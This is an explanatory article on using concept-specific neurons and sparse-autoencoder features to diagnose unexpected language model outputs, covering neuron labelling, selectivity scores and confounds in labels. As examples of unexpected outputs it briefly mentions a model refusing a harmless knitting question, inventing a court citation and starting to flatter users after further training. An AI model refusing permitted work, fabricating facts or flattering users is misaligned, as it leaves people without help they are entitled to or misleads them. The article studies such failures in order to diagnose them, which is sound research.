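# Concept-Specific Neurons as Diagnostics of Unexpected Language Model Outputs

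## Neurons, concepts and unexpected outputs

A concept-specific neuron is a unit inside a language model that responds much more strongly to one concept, such as Bible verses, the Chinese language or computer security, than to ordinary text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal workings of neural networks, use these neurons to investigate unexpected outputs. Suppose a user asks what "sl1, k2tog, psso" means in a knitting pattern, the model refuses to help, and researchers find that a neuron for computer security was strongly active. This off-topic activity suggests that the model may have treated the abbreviations as attack code, but that explanation could be quite wrong. Judging it requires some knowledge of what a neuron is and what can be concluded from its activity.

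### How a neuron works

Much of the research on language model neurons uses Llama-3.1-8B, whose weights Meta released for download. Like other language models, it works on tokens, which are short strings of characters from a fixed vocabulary. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and an average of 3.94 characters of English per token, so a common word is often one token and a rare word several. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

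Inside the model, each token has a running vector of 4,096 numbers, the residual stream. It starts as a fixed vector for that token and then passes through 32 layers. A layer has an attention block, which carries information between tokens, and an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector of each token separately. Both blocks read from the residual stream and add their results to it:

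residual stream after layer i = residual stream before it + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into next-token probabilities. Because each block only adds to this vector, a researcher can separate the sum into its parts and examine what each contributed.

The neurons are in the MLP blocks. Each has three vectors of weights, which stay fixed once training ends: a gate vector g, an up vector u and a down vector d. Let z be the residual stream as it enters the block. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, give the neuron's activation at that token as

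a = SiLU(g · z) × (u · z), where SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x))

The dot product g · z is large when z points the same way as g. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks strongly negative ones to nearly zero, so SiLU(g · z) acts as a gate on u · z. With g · z = 2 and u · z = 3, the activation is about 5.3. If g · z drops to −4, the activation is about −0.2 and the neuron is nearly inactive. The neuron then adds a × d to the residual stream, which changes the input to later layers and, eventually, the output.

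Activations can also be strongly negative, and a neuron's positive and negative activations may correspond to different subjects. Choi and colleagues show a neuron labeled "West/East coast". Its most negative activations occur in passages about places such as Puget Sound, and its most positive ones in passages that mention the eastern Sierra or the east coast.

Each MLP block in Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, which makes 458,752 across the 32 layers. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore produces about 46 million activations. Nobody can read that many numbers, so investigators work from labels, which are short descriptions of what each neuron responds to. A person or another language model writes a label by looking at the passages on which the neuron was most active and describing what they have in common. Choi and colleagues score a label by having a second model use it to predict the neuron's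 activations on new text, then correlating the predictions with the real activations. One of their labels, "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning", scored 0.83. Their automatic labels averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for labels written by people.

### Several meanings in one neuron

Many neurons are hard to label because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. On Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues the internal components of language models, a user listed phrases about the 9/11 attacks along with the words "If", "Drug" and "Share" for one neuron in GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. The neuron's automatic label is "words related to errors and issues". *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a way to label such neurons by sorting the passages that activate a neuron into groups and refining a description for each group. The resulting labels predict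 activations better than labels made in a single pass.

The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a model's activations encode m concepts in a space of only d dimensions, with m much larger than d (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). A d-dimensional space can hold only d directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. For example, two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 1/64 in size, where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction. A model can therefore represent every concept with its own direction and only slight interference, as long as any one text contains few of the concepts. These directions cannot all line up with single neurons, so each neuron partly represents several concepts and each concept is spread over several neurons.

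Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons for all its concepts.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing the mixture. It is a second network that rewrites a vector of activations h as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Its encoder computes a strength for every direction, mostly zeros, and its decoder multiplies the directions by their strengths and adds them up to give a reconstruction h′. In the standard version, training minimises

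‖h − h′‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second pushes most strengths to zero. Each direction in the set is a feature. One published SAE for layer 21 of Llama-3.1-8B has about 32,000 features, eight for each dimension of the residual stream. Neuronpedia labels one of them "references to biblical texts and verses". An investigator can use a feature much like a neuron, since it has a label and an activation at every token. But the feature is part of the SAE, not the model, and the SAE's reconstruction always has some error.

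Features may not be worth this effort. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that would reproduce how Llama-3.1-8B matches verbs to their subjects. About 200 neurons were nearly enough, so neurons described this behavior as compactly as SAE features. But grammar is a narrow test, and the result does not show that neurons can be labeled as clearly as features.

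To build a probe, an investigator chooses a property in advance, collects texts with and without it, records the model's activations h on each text, and trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier is often logistic regression, which learns a weight vector w and an offset b such that w · h + b is positive when the property is present. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the model uses it.

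### Three claims in every diagnosis

An output counts as unexpected when a competent reader of the prompt would not have predicted it and nothing in the text suggests where it came from. Examples include a wrong answer to an easy question, a reply in a language the user never used, a refusal of a harmless request, and an invented fact such as a citation to a court case that never took place. A failed attempt at a very hard proof does not count. A change of character can also be unexpected, as when a blunt model starts to flatter its users after further training.

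Whatever the output, anyone who explains it by pointing to an off-topic neuron makes three claims. In the knitting example they are:

1. The label is right. The neuron responds to computer security and not mainly to something else.
2. The activity is abnormal. The neuron is more active than it usually is on text of this kind.
3. The activity helped cause the output. With the neuron at its usual level, the refusal would have been less likely.

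Any one of the three can be false while the other two are true. Suppose the label is wrong, and the neuron responds to any dense string of letters and digits, including part numbers and chess notation. Its activation is still far above normal for a chat about wool, and lowering it still stops the refusal. The investigator has found a real cause but misdescribed it, so a fix aimed at security topics would not work. Some published labels are this inaccurate. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, examined a GPT-2 feature that Neuronpedia labeled "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". The feature was active on 47.5% of all inputs and responded about equally to both senses of 232 ambiguous words, including "church", "kick" and "cell".

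Even if the label is right, the neuron may be just as active on questions the model answers normally. Suppose the security neuron has an activation of 0.8 on this question, and about 0.8 on hundreds of other knitting questions that the model answered. Setting it to zero might still turn this refusal into an answer, because changing any of many different neurons can tip a close decision. But the neuron's activity can't explain why the model refused this question and answered the others. Ordinary activity is easy to mistake for unusual activity because models reuse neurons across subjects. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that add numbers. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%. The model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays and hours. When asked for the month six months after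 August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Someone who had labeled these neurons "sums of numbers" would think their activity on a calendar question was off-topic, even though the model normally uses them to answer such questions.

In the last case, the neuron's label is correct and its activity is abnormally high, at 5 instead of the 0.8 that is usual for knitting questions. Resetting the activity to 0.8 doesn't change the output, because the company that runs the chatbot had instructed it to answer only questions about billing. The chatbot would have refused any question about wool.

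A test like this can also wrongly rule out a neuron that contributes to an output. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that make words starting with a vowel more likely after "an". Removing any one of them did almost nothing. Removing all six changed the probability of the model's first choice, which had averaged 0.57, by 0.42 on average. A neuron that has little effect when removed alone may therefore be one of several that have the same function, and an investigator who tests them one at a time could wrongly rule out the whole group.

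### Two kinds of spurious correlation

A spurious correlation is a link that holds in some set of examples but not in general, and when using concept-specific neurons to diagnose unexpected outputs, it matters whose examples they are.

The correlation is a learned shortcut if the model picked it up from its training data and now relies on it. Perhaps strings like "k2tog" appeared in training mostly beside hacking material that the model learned to refuse, and now it refuses them anywhere. The method is meant to find such shortcuts. Choi and colleagues give the discovery of "learned spurious correlations" as one reason to trace a model's behaviour to its neurons.

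The examples an investigator uses to label a neuron can confound the label. Suppose the passages that most activated a neuron labelled "computer security" all came from hacking forums and were full of dense strings. These passages don't show which property the neuron responds to, so the label is a guess.

When a neuron labeled "computer security" is active on a knitting pattern, either the model connects the two subjects, which would be a discovery, or the label is wrong. More examples of the same sort will not show which explanation is right, because both fit them. Testing the explanations requires texts that are about security or contain code-like notation, but not both, such as a security essay with no code in it and a page of chess notation.

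Ait Hou and Hwa separated words from meanings in a similar way. They took 407 ambiguous words, such as "bank", and compared neuron activity in pairs of sentences. Some pairs shared a word but not a meaning (a bank that lends money and the bank of a river), and others shared a meaning but not a word. In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activity was more similar when the sentences shared a word, the opposite of what we would expect if neurons responded mainly to meaning. In the largest model, Llama-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for pairs that shared a word and 0.076 for pairs that shared a meaning. Between 18% and 36% of the SAE features active on these words also failed to separate the two senses.

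They also probed the GPT-2 neurons that did not distinguish word senses. A probe on those neurons could identify the word about 85% of the time but picked the right sense only 42% of the time, which is near chance. Many labels that name a topic may therefore belong to neurons that track a word. One feature on Neuronpedia has a label of each kind, "phrases related to surveillance and monitoring" and "instances of the word 'monitoring'". If it were active on a leaflet about monitoring blood sugar, the first label would make that activity look sinister, while the second would make it look trivial.

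### History

Barez and colleagues trace the inspection of single neurons in language models to 2015 and 2016, when researchers looked through recurrent networks by hand and found units that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. In 2017 a team at OpenAI trained a network only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and found that a single unit, the "sentiment neuron", tracked whether a review was favourable. In 2021 another OpenAI team described "multimodal neurons" in CLIP, a model that matches images with text; one responded to Spider-Man in photographs, in drawings and as a written name. Models grew too large to inspect by hand, and in May 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to label the neurons of the much older GPT-2, as Willison's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* summarised at the time. The labels were mostly weak. According to *superposition is not just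 neuron polysemanticity*, the short explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 of 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. In October 2024 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, labelled every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at about $0.046 a neuron, or some $21,000 for the model. It released the labels with Monitor, an interface for looking up which neurons contributed to an answer. Steinhardt presented Monitor as a way to understand puzzling behaviour in *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, a talk that December. By November 2026 Neuronpedia listed 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

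## Finding the neurons that respond to a concept

An investigator can start from the neurons that were active on a prompt or from a concept they suspect is involved. In the knitting example, they could list the neurons that were most active on the pattern and read their labels, with no theory of what went wrong. Or they could suspect computer security from the wording of the refusal and look for the neurons that respond most to that subject. The first method works only if someone has already labeled the model's neurons. The second needs only example texts, but it can't find a concept the investigator didn't think of.

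### From a neuron to a label

Choi and colleagues produced Transluce's labels for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from a million chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text, cut into passages of at most 95 tokens. For each neuron, they kept the passages where its activation peaked highest. They gave 10 to 20 of these passages, with the tokens that most activated the neuron marked, to a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and had it generate a short description. They did this 25 times per neuron, with a different selection of passages each time.

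They scored each description by how well a second model, the simulator, could use it to predict the neuron's activations on 25 new passages, and kept the description with the highest score. The neuron was highly active on 20 of these passages, and the other 5 were random. The random passages lower the scores of vague descriptions, which lead the simulator to predict activity everywhere.

Descriptions need to be scored because a plausible one can be wrong. For one neuron in the last layer, the top passages included a notice to shareholders, a software bug report and an Italian text about black holes. The description "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored only 0.01, while one that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The neuron responds to spelling, and the passages looked technical by coincidence.

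A neuron's positive and negative activations can correspond to different subjects, so Choi and colleagues described them separately, giving 917,504 descriptions for 458,752 neurons. Anyone looking up a neuron has to check the sign of its activation to know which description applies.

The average score of 0.61, against 0.55 for human labels, comes from a sample of 100 neurons. The human expert spent about 3.6 minutes per neuron and could revise each label after seeing its score, yet the automatic label scored higher for 75 of the 100. At that pace, writing all 917,504 descriptions by hand would take about 55,000 hours. But the meaning of a score depends heavily on the simulator. When Choi and colleagues replaced their fine-tuned simulator with a larger model that had no special training for the task, the averages fell to 0.38 for automatic labels and 0.34 for human labels. Feldhus and Kopf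 (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, add that a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at matching patterns rather than the quality of the description.

A more serious problem for diagnosis is that the labels describe what a neuron responds to when its activation is near its peak. Choi and colleagues found that the neurons with the most influence on an output were often activated below that range, where the label may not apply. Average label quality also falls from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rises, so labels near layer 11 deserve more suspicion.

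### From a concept to its neurons

To find neurons that respond to a concept, an investigator collects N₊ sentences that contain the concept and N₋ sentences that do not, runs the model on all of them, and records each neuron's highest activation in each sentence. Three common selectivity scores measure how well a neuron's recorded activations separate the two sets.

**Average precision.** *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (2020) treats each neuron as a detector for the concept and calls the best detectors "expert units". The investigator sorts all the sentences by the neuron's activation, highest first. The precision at position k is the share of the first k sentences that contain the concept, and

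AP = (1 / N₊) × (sum of the precision at every position that holds a positive sentence)

A neuron scores 1 if it ranks every positive sentence above every negative one, and about N₊ / (N₊ + N₋) if it is unrelated to the concept.

**Difference in mean activation.** Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features that respond to a single language. Their score for a feature and a language L is

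ν = (mean activation on text in L) − (average of the mean activations in the other languages)

The other languages count equally, regardless of how much text each contributes. One feature in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, had a high mean activation on Chinese and a low one on the other nine languages. For most languages, a single feature scored far above the rest.

**Gap in firing frequency.** Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, define a unit's firing frequency on a concept as the share of the concept's texts on which its activation is above zero. Subtracting the frequency on other texts gives the gap:

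gap = f(concept) − f(other texts)

This works well for SAE features, which are exactly zero on most text. Neuron activations are almost never exactly zero, so an investigator has to choose a threshold t and count the activations above it.

The scores can disagree. Suppose an investigator looking for Bible neurons has four Bible passages and four others, and two neurons have these peak activations:

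| | Bible passages | Other passages | AP | Difference in means | Firing gap (t = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 12, 8, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.73 | 4.6 | 0.50 |
| Neuron B | 3.0, 2.8, 2.6, 2.4 | 2.0, 1.8, 1.4, 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.3 | 0.25 |

For neuron A, the Bible passages rank 1st, 2nd, 7th and 8th, so its AP is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/7 + 4/8) / 4 = 0.73. For neuron B, the four Bible passages rank first, so its AP is 1. Neuron A is higher on the other two scores because it is very active on two Bible passages and quiet on everything else. The firing gap also depends on the threshold. With t = 2.2, neuron B's gap rises to 1 and neuron A's stays at 0.5. AP depends only on the order of the activations, not their size, while a few extreme values can dominate a mean.

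Neuron B is better for deciding whether a passage is biblical, but neuron A is more useful for investigating a model's activity on a knitting pattern, where an activation of 2 would stand out in neuron A and be ordinary in neuron B.

Eight passages are far too few for a real search. A neuron with no connection to the Bible would still respond more strongly to all four Bible passages than to the other four one time in 70 by chance. Across 458,752 neurons, that would give about 6,550 perfect scores. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, measured how many sentences are needed for a stable result. They repeated the search eight times with different random sentences, and the resulting sets of experts overlapped by about 0.8, where 1 means identical sets. Going beyond 300 positive sentences helped little, and they settled on 400 positive and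 1,000 negative ones.

More negative sentences were not always better. With 2,000 of them, the sets of strict experts agreed less. Fedzechkina and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation, since a sentence collected for "cat" may also mention dogs, making it a poor negative example for "dog".

The choice of negatives also determines how specific a result is. In a model with 12 billion parameters, Fedzechkina and colleagues found that 42% of the neurons that were experts for all of "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" were also experts for "animal", compared with less than 9% in comparison groups. A search for dog neurons may therefore return animal neurons unless the negative set contains plenty of text about other animals. For the same reason, the negatives in a search for security neurons in the knitting case should include harmless text full of abbreviations.

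An investigator can find relevant neurons with examples in a different language from that of the unexpected output. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2025) computed AP for MLP neurons in multilingual models and followed 200 concepts through training. Early in training, different neurons were experts for the same concept in different languages, but by the end there was much more overlap. Manipulating the neurons that were experts for a concept in Spanish text made the model write coherent English about that concept.

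There is also some evidence that AP finds neurons that affect what a model writes. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2021), in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, took the units in a large version of GPT-2 with the highest AP for "bird" and held them at the values they usually have in text about birds. With 60 of the model's 414,720 units fixed, a story that began "Once upon a time" became about house sparrows. With 200 fixed, the model repeated the word "bird". They could also induce "lead" as a metal or as an advantage in a race, because they had collected separate example sentences for each sense. But these results involve dozens of units at once, so they don't show that any single expert has much effect.

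### Labels from what a neuron promotes

The methods so far describe the text that activates a neuron. But a neuron also adds a × d to the residual stream, which makes some next tokens more likely and others less likely. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on text about business and competition but promotes words about war. This combination suggests that the feature helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

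They tested two ways of labeling a unit by its output. The cheaper one, VocabProj, multiplies the unit's output direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for each token:

w = W × LayerNorm(d)

Here d is the neuron's down vector or the feature's direction, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and W is the unembedding matrix. The result w has one number per token in the vocabulary. A language model is given the 50 tokens with the highest numbers and the 50 with the lowest, and writes a label. This method takes a single matrix multiplication, but it ignores what later layers do with the unit's contribution, and it works worst for units in early layers. The other method, TokenChange, includes those later effects. It sets the unit to a high value while the model processes 32 short random passages, and records which tokens' scores change most.

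Gur-Arieh and colleagues then tested each kind of label in two ways. In the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and the label passed if the first five activated the unit more on average. In the output test, a judge saw three sets of text, one written with the labeled unit raised and two with random units raised. The judge had to pick the set that matched the label, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

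Transluce's labels for 2,560 neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct passed the input test 89.8% of the time, compared with 71.2% for labels from VocabProj. The order reversed on the output test, where labels made from activating text did worse than labels made from promoted tokens. Scores on the output test were generally low. They reached only 45% to 50% for units in MLP blocks, perhaps because one unit changes the residual stream too little to steer a whole text. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests.

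To see how often the two kinds disagree, Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared them by hand for 100 SAE features:

- For 41%, the two labels matched.
- For 23%, the output label named a broader concept than the activating passages did.
- For another 23%, the labels covered different aspects that made sense together. One feature was active on mentions of political events and promoted words for days, weeks and months.
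- For 13%, the labels had no clear relation.

All 100 features had labels that passed both tests, so disagreement may be more common among published labels as a whole.

When a feature's input and output labels differ, they are useful for different parts of a diagnosis. Suppose a model asked to summarize a company merger starts writing about troops and sieges. If the war feature's input label is "business competition", an investigator scanning for off-topic activity would pass over it, but could connect it to the strange text from its output label. In the knitting case, the useful labels might be those of neurons that promote the opening words of a refusal, whatever activates them.

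Output labels can also reveal units that a search by activating text misses. Neuronpedia lists some SAE features as dead because no passage in its dataset activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the output labels and promoted tokens of 1,850 such features in Gemma 2 2B to write new prompts. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features on the residual stream but only 9.1% of those on MLP blocks. Most of the successful prompts were strange, often a start-of-text marker followed by one token. Unexpected outputs can also come from unusual inputs, so a unit that doesn't activate on ordinary web text may still help explain them.

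### Neurons or SAE features

All of these methods work on both neurons and SAE features, so an investigator has to decide which to examine. Neurons are already part of the model, but finding features requires training an SAE for each layer of interest, and a new version of the model may need new SAEs. Public SAEs now exist for several open models, which saves most of this work for anyone studying those models.

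The neurons account exactly for what the MLP blocks do, but they leave out the attention blocks. An SAE trained on the residual stream includes what attention has added, but its reconstruction has errors, and in some of the Gemma SAEs up to 29% of the features are dead. SAE training can also split one concept across several features, or leave a general feature inactive on cases that a narrower one covers.

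The main argument for features is that they should mix fewer meanings than neurons, which is why Deng and colleagues chose them. Earlier studies had also needed far fewer features than neurons to account for a behavior. In January 2026 Arora and colleagues showed that this advantage came largely from how the comparison was set up. The earlier studies had used the MLP block's output, the 4,096 numbers it adds to the residual stream, and each of those numbers sums contributions from all 14,336 neurons in the layer. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations instead, they needed about a hundredth as many units. A more accurate attribution method, which uses gradients to estimate each neuron's effect on the output, closed the rest of the gap with features from SAEs trained on MLP outputs.

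Their first test was the one on matching verbs to subjects, in which about 200 neurons were nearly enough. It used sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers like", which "does" can continue but "do" cannot. Let m be the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the incorrect one. Arora and colleagues kept a small set of units, called a circuit, held all other units of the same kind at their average activations, and computed

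faithfulness = (m with the circuit − m with no units kept) / (m in the full model − m with no units kept)

Faithfulness was close to 1 when the 200 neurons kept their original values and the rest were held at their averages. Holding only those 200 at their averages nearly eliminated the model's preference for the correct verb.

In their other test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. For Dallas, it has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The attribution method picked out 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues used Transluce's labels to select 23 of them by hand and sorted these into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activity of any group except "state" changed the model's first choice of answer. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group produced the capital of another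 state. Changing a single neuron in the "say a capital" group switched the answer from the capital to the name of the state for most of the 50 cities.

A few neurons can account for a step of reasoning, but they aren't necessarily easy to interpret. The 23 neurons were the ones with meaningful labels, fewer than a tenth of those that attribution found. Even among these, one neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group has a label about words ending in "un". An investigator who didn't already know the answer might not have grouped them this way.

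Fereidouni and colleagues measured directly how well units keep concepts apart. For a given unit, they collected its activations on each of k concepts, such as news about sport, business, science and world affairs, and compared the k distributions:

separability = √(JSD / log₂ k), where JSD = H(average of the k distributions) − average of their H values

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The score is 0 if the unit's activations look the same for every concept and 1 if its activations for different concepts never overlap. On the news topics, units in Gemma 2 2B averaged 0.37, compared with 0.65 for an SAE with about 16,000 features and 0.71 for one with about 65,000. Different concepts still activated some of the same SAE features. Of the 80 most active units for each of four parts of speech, about 18% were common to all four in the smaller SAE, compared with about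 38% among the model's own units.

This seems to contradict Arora and colleagues, but the "neurons" that Fereidouni and colleagues measured were single coordinates of the residual stream, which are sums of many contributions, much like the MLP outputs that had made neurons look bad in earlier studies. The score also favors features in one respect, because any unit active for only one concept automatically gets a 1, and features are inactive most of the time. How MLP neurons would score on this measure is still unknown.

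For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, starting with neurons takes less work because the Transluce labels are available. If the model spreads the concept over so many neurons that no single one separates it well, a feature may do better. An investigator can check by computing the same selectivity scores for neurons and features on the same example sentences.

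## Checking whether a neuron's label is right

Texts that share a concept usually share other properties too, such as a word, format, length or source, and a neuron may respond to one of those instead. Detecting this labelling confound requires counterexamples, which are texts that have the concept without the other property, or the other property without the concept.

### How confounds arise

If an investigator searches for security neurons with posts from hacking forums as positive examples and everyday conversation as negative ones, the search may return neurons that respond to security, to dense notation or only to attack code. Their average activations could be:

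| Neuron responds to | Forum posts | Conversation | Security essay without code | Chess notation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Dense notation | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Attack code only | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three neurons give the same result on the forum posts and the conversation. They differ only on the essay and the chess notation, which the investigator did not collect.

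Text length is easier to overlook. Many searches record a neuron's highest activation in each text, and a longer text has more chances to produce a high one. If a neuron's activation exceeds 2 on a random 1% of ordinary tokens, it will do so at least once in 18% of 20-token texts and in 87% of 200-token texts. If the positives were long forum posts and the negatives were short chat messages, this neuron would look like a security neuron even though its activation is unrelated to security.

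### One neuron on four datasets

The best-known case in which the source of the texts confounded a neuron's label involves BERT, a 2018 Google model that turns a sentence into vectors instead of continuing it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and read the ones that most activated each neuron. For neuron 221, the top questions from Quora asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date, and those from online novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. Anyone who used only one of these collections would have found a clear label for the neuron, but the label would have depended on the collection.

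Pairs of annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set came from the top of a neuron's ranking or was random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and in 14% of the random sets. Across the four collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. Both annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets from rankings along random directions in the model's activation space. A clear pattern among the top sentences is therefore weak evidence that a neuron represents anything in particular.

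Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences get similar vectors, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to be close together and alike. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences found there differ from one collection to the next. The annotators also contributed to the illusion, with one reporting 1.6 patterns per direction and another 0.56.

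Some of the directions did have a stable meaning. For 1.9% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily as activation increased in all four collections. By chance, this would happen for 1.7% of pairs in a single collection and almost none in all four.

The result applies less directly to MLP neurons. BERT's "neurons" here are the 768 coordinates of its final vector for a marker token at the start of each sentence, and each coordinate probably mixes more meanings than one MLP neuron does. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that MLP neurons that promote one particular next token are less prone to the illusion. Its prompts came from the Pile, a large mixture of text collections, and the prompts that activated each unit most strongly came from at least two of those collections. But the paper acknowledges that the illusion could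 still occur if a neuron's highest activations all come from one kind of text.

Transluce also pooled texts from different sources for its labels. Pooling does not remove the problem. If a neuron peaks on hacking forums, forum posts will fill its list of top passages however much other text is in the pool. Reading the top passages from each source separately is safer.

### Testing what a label predicts

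A label implies that the neuron is active on everything the label covers and on nothing else. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested both parts of this claim on the labels GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. They sampled 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 whose labels scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of all labels.

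For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each into a sentence. The label's precision is the share of these on which the neuron was active. GPT-3.5 also judged whether the label covered text from a large corpus that had activated the neuron. The label's recall is the share of this text that it covered. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, so the labels missed half of what activated their neurons on average.

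The neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday". It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. A neuron labeled "color-related words" responded to violet and pink but not magenta.

These labels had scored well because GPT-4's scoring used only ten passages per neuron, five with top activations and five random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about half of what it covers. The score will reveal this only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance is

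1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.5%

Transluce's scores have the same weakness, since only 5 of their 25 passages are random. An investigator can avoid it by writing texts that the label covers, rather than relying on a sample to include them.

Vague wording makes labels harder to test. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels contain the phrase "related to". If a neuron is labeled "mentions of pizza and related food items" and stays inactive on "lasagna", it is unclear whether that counts as an error.

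Huang and colleagues also checked whether the labels picked out neurons that affect the output. They gave the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the activations of a chosen set of neurons with their values from "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the answer should change to 2001. On most tasks, though not on numbers, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels did about as well as randomly chosen ones. Neurons chosen because their activations correlated with the relevant words did much better, so the model did have neurons that carried these concepts, but the labels did not reliably identify them. Even then, changing the answer took hundreds of neurons, and no single neuron changed the model's behavior.

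Labels have probably improved since 2023. Most of Transluce's labels passed the input test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues. But that test is much easier to pass, because it compares only averages. The label "days of the week" could pass even if the neuron responded to "Wednesday" and ignored "Thursday".

### Meanings below the peak

A neuron may respond to something else at activations below the peak that its label describes. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, recorded activations on texts sorted by topic or emotion. For any one concept, a neuron's activations formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and the distributions for different concepts often had different centers. They define a concept's range as

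μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ

where μ is the neuron's mean activation on texts with that concept and σ is the standard deviation. If the distribution is normal, the range holds about 98.8% of the activations.

Suppose a neuron labeled "computer security" reaches 8 to 10 on attack code. On part numbers, its activation averages 3, with a standard deviation of 0.6 and a range of 1.5 to 4.5. An activation of 3.1 on the knitting pattern is within the range for part numbers and far below the values for attack code, so dense notation explains it better than security does. Such cases may be common, since Choi and colleagues often found influential neurons active below their peak.

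Haider and colleagues tested the activation ranges by trying to make models fail to recognize one category while still recognizing the others. One method always set the category's most active neurons to zero, and the other set each of these neurons to zero only when its activation fell in the category's range. In GPT-2, on encyclopedia articles in 14 categories, both methods cut accuracy on the target category by about 0.8. Accuracy on the other categories fell by 0.154 with the first method and by only 0.015 with the second.

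The separation was much poorer in Llama-3.2-3B, where accuracy on the other categories fell by 0.66 with ranges and 0.91 without them. Activations outside the target's range are left unchanged, so the other categories must often have had activations inside it. Even in GPT-2, one neuron had almost the same distribution for all four news topics. Haider and colleagues describe the overlap as minimal in the abstract of the 2026 journal version, but that seems too strong for these Llama results. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, so whether MLP neurons have cleaner ranges remains open.

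*NeuronScope* labels each of a neuron's meanings separately. GPT-4o first describes the passages that activate the neuron most, without trying to find a single theme, and then splits the description into separate conditions, such as "active on the symbol #". A clustering algorithm groups similar conditions, and GPT-4o rewrites each group's label up to five times, guided by how well each version predicts the neuron's activations.

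Transluce's label for neuron 10873 in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B is about brand names and trademarks. The neuron's top passages include "homedepot" and "americanstandard", which are also joined words, a likely confound. *NeuronScope* uses this neuron as an example and gives it three labels, which cover parts of domain names, brand names made by joining words, and words joined in the style of programming, such as camel case. An investigator who had only Transluce's label and saw the neuron active on a page of code would wonder why the model was representing brands, when the joined words are a simpler explanation.

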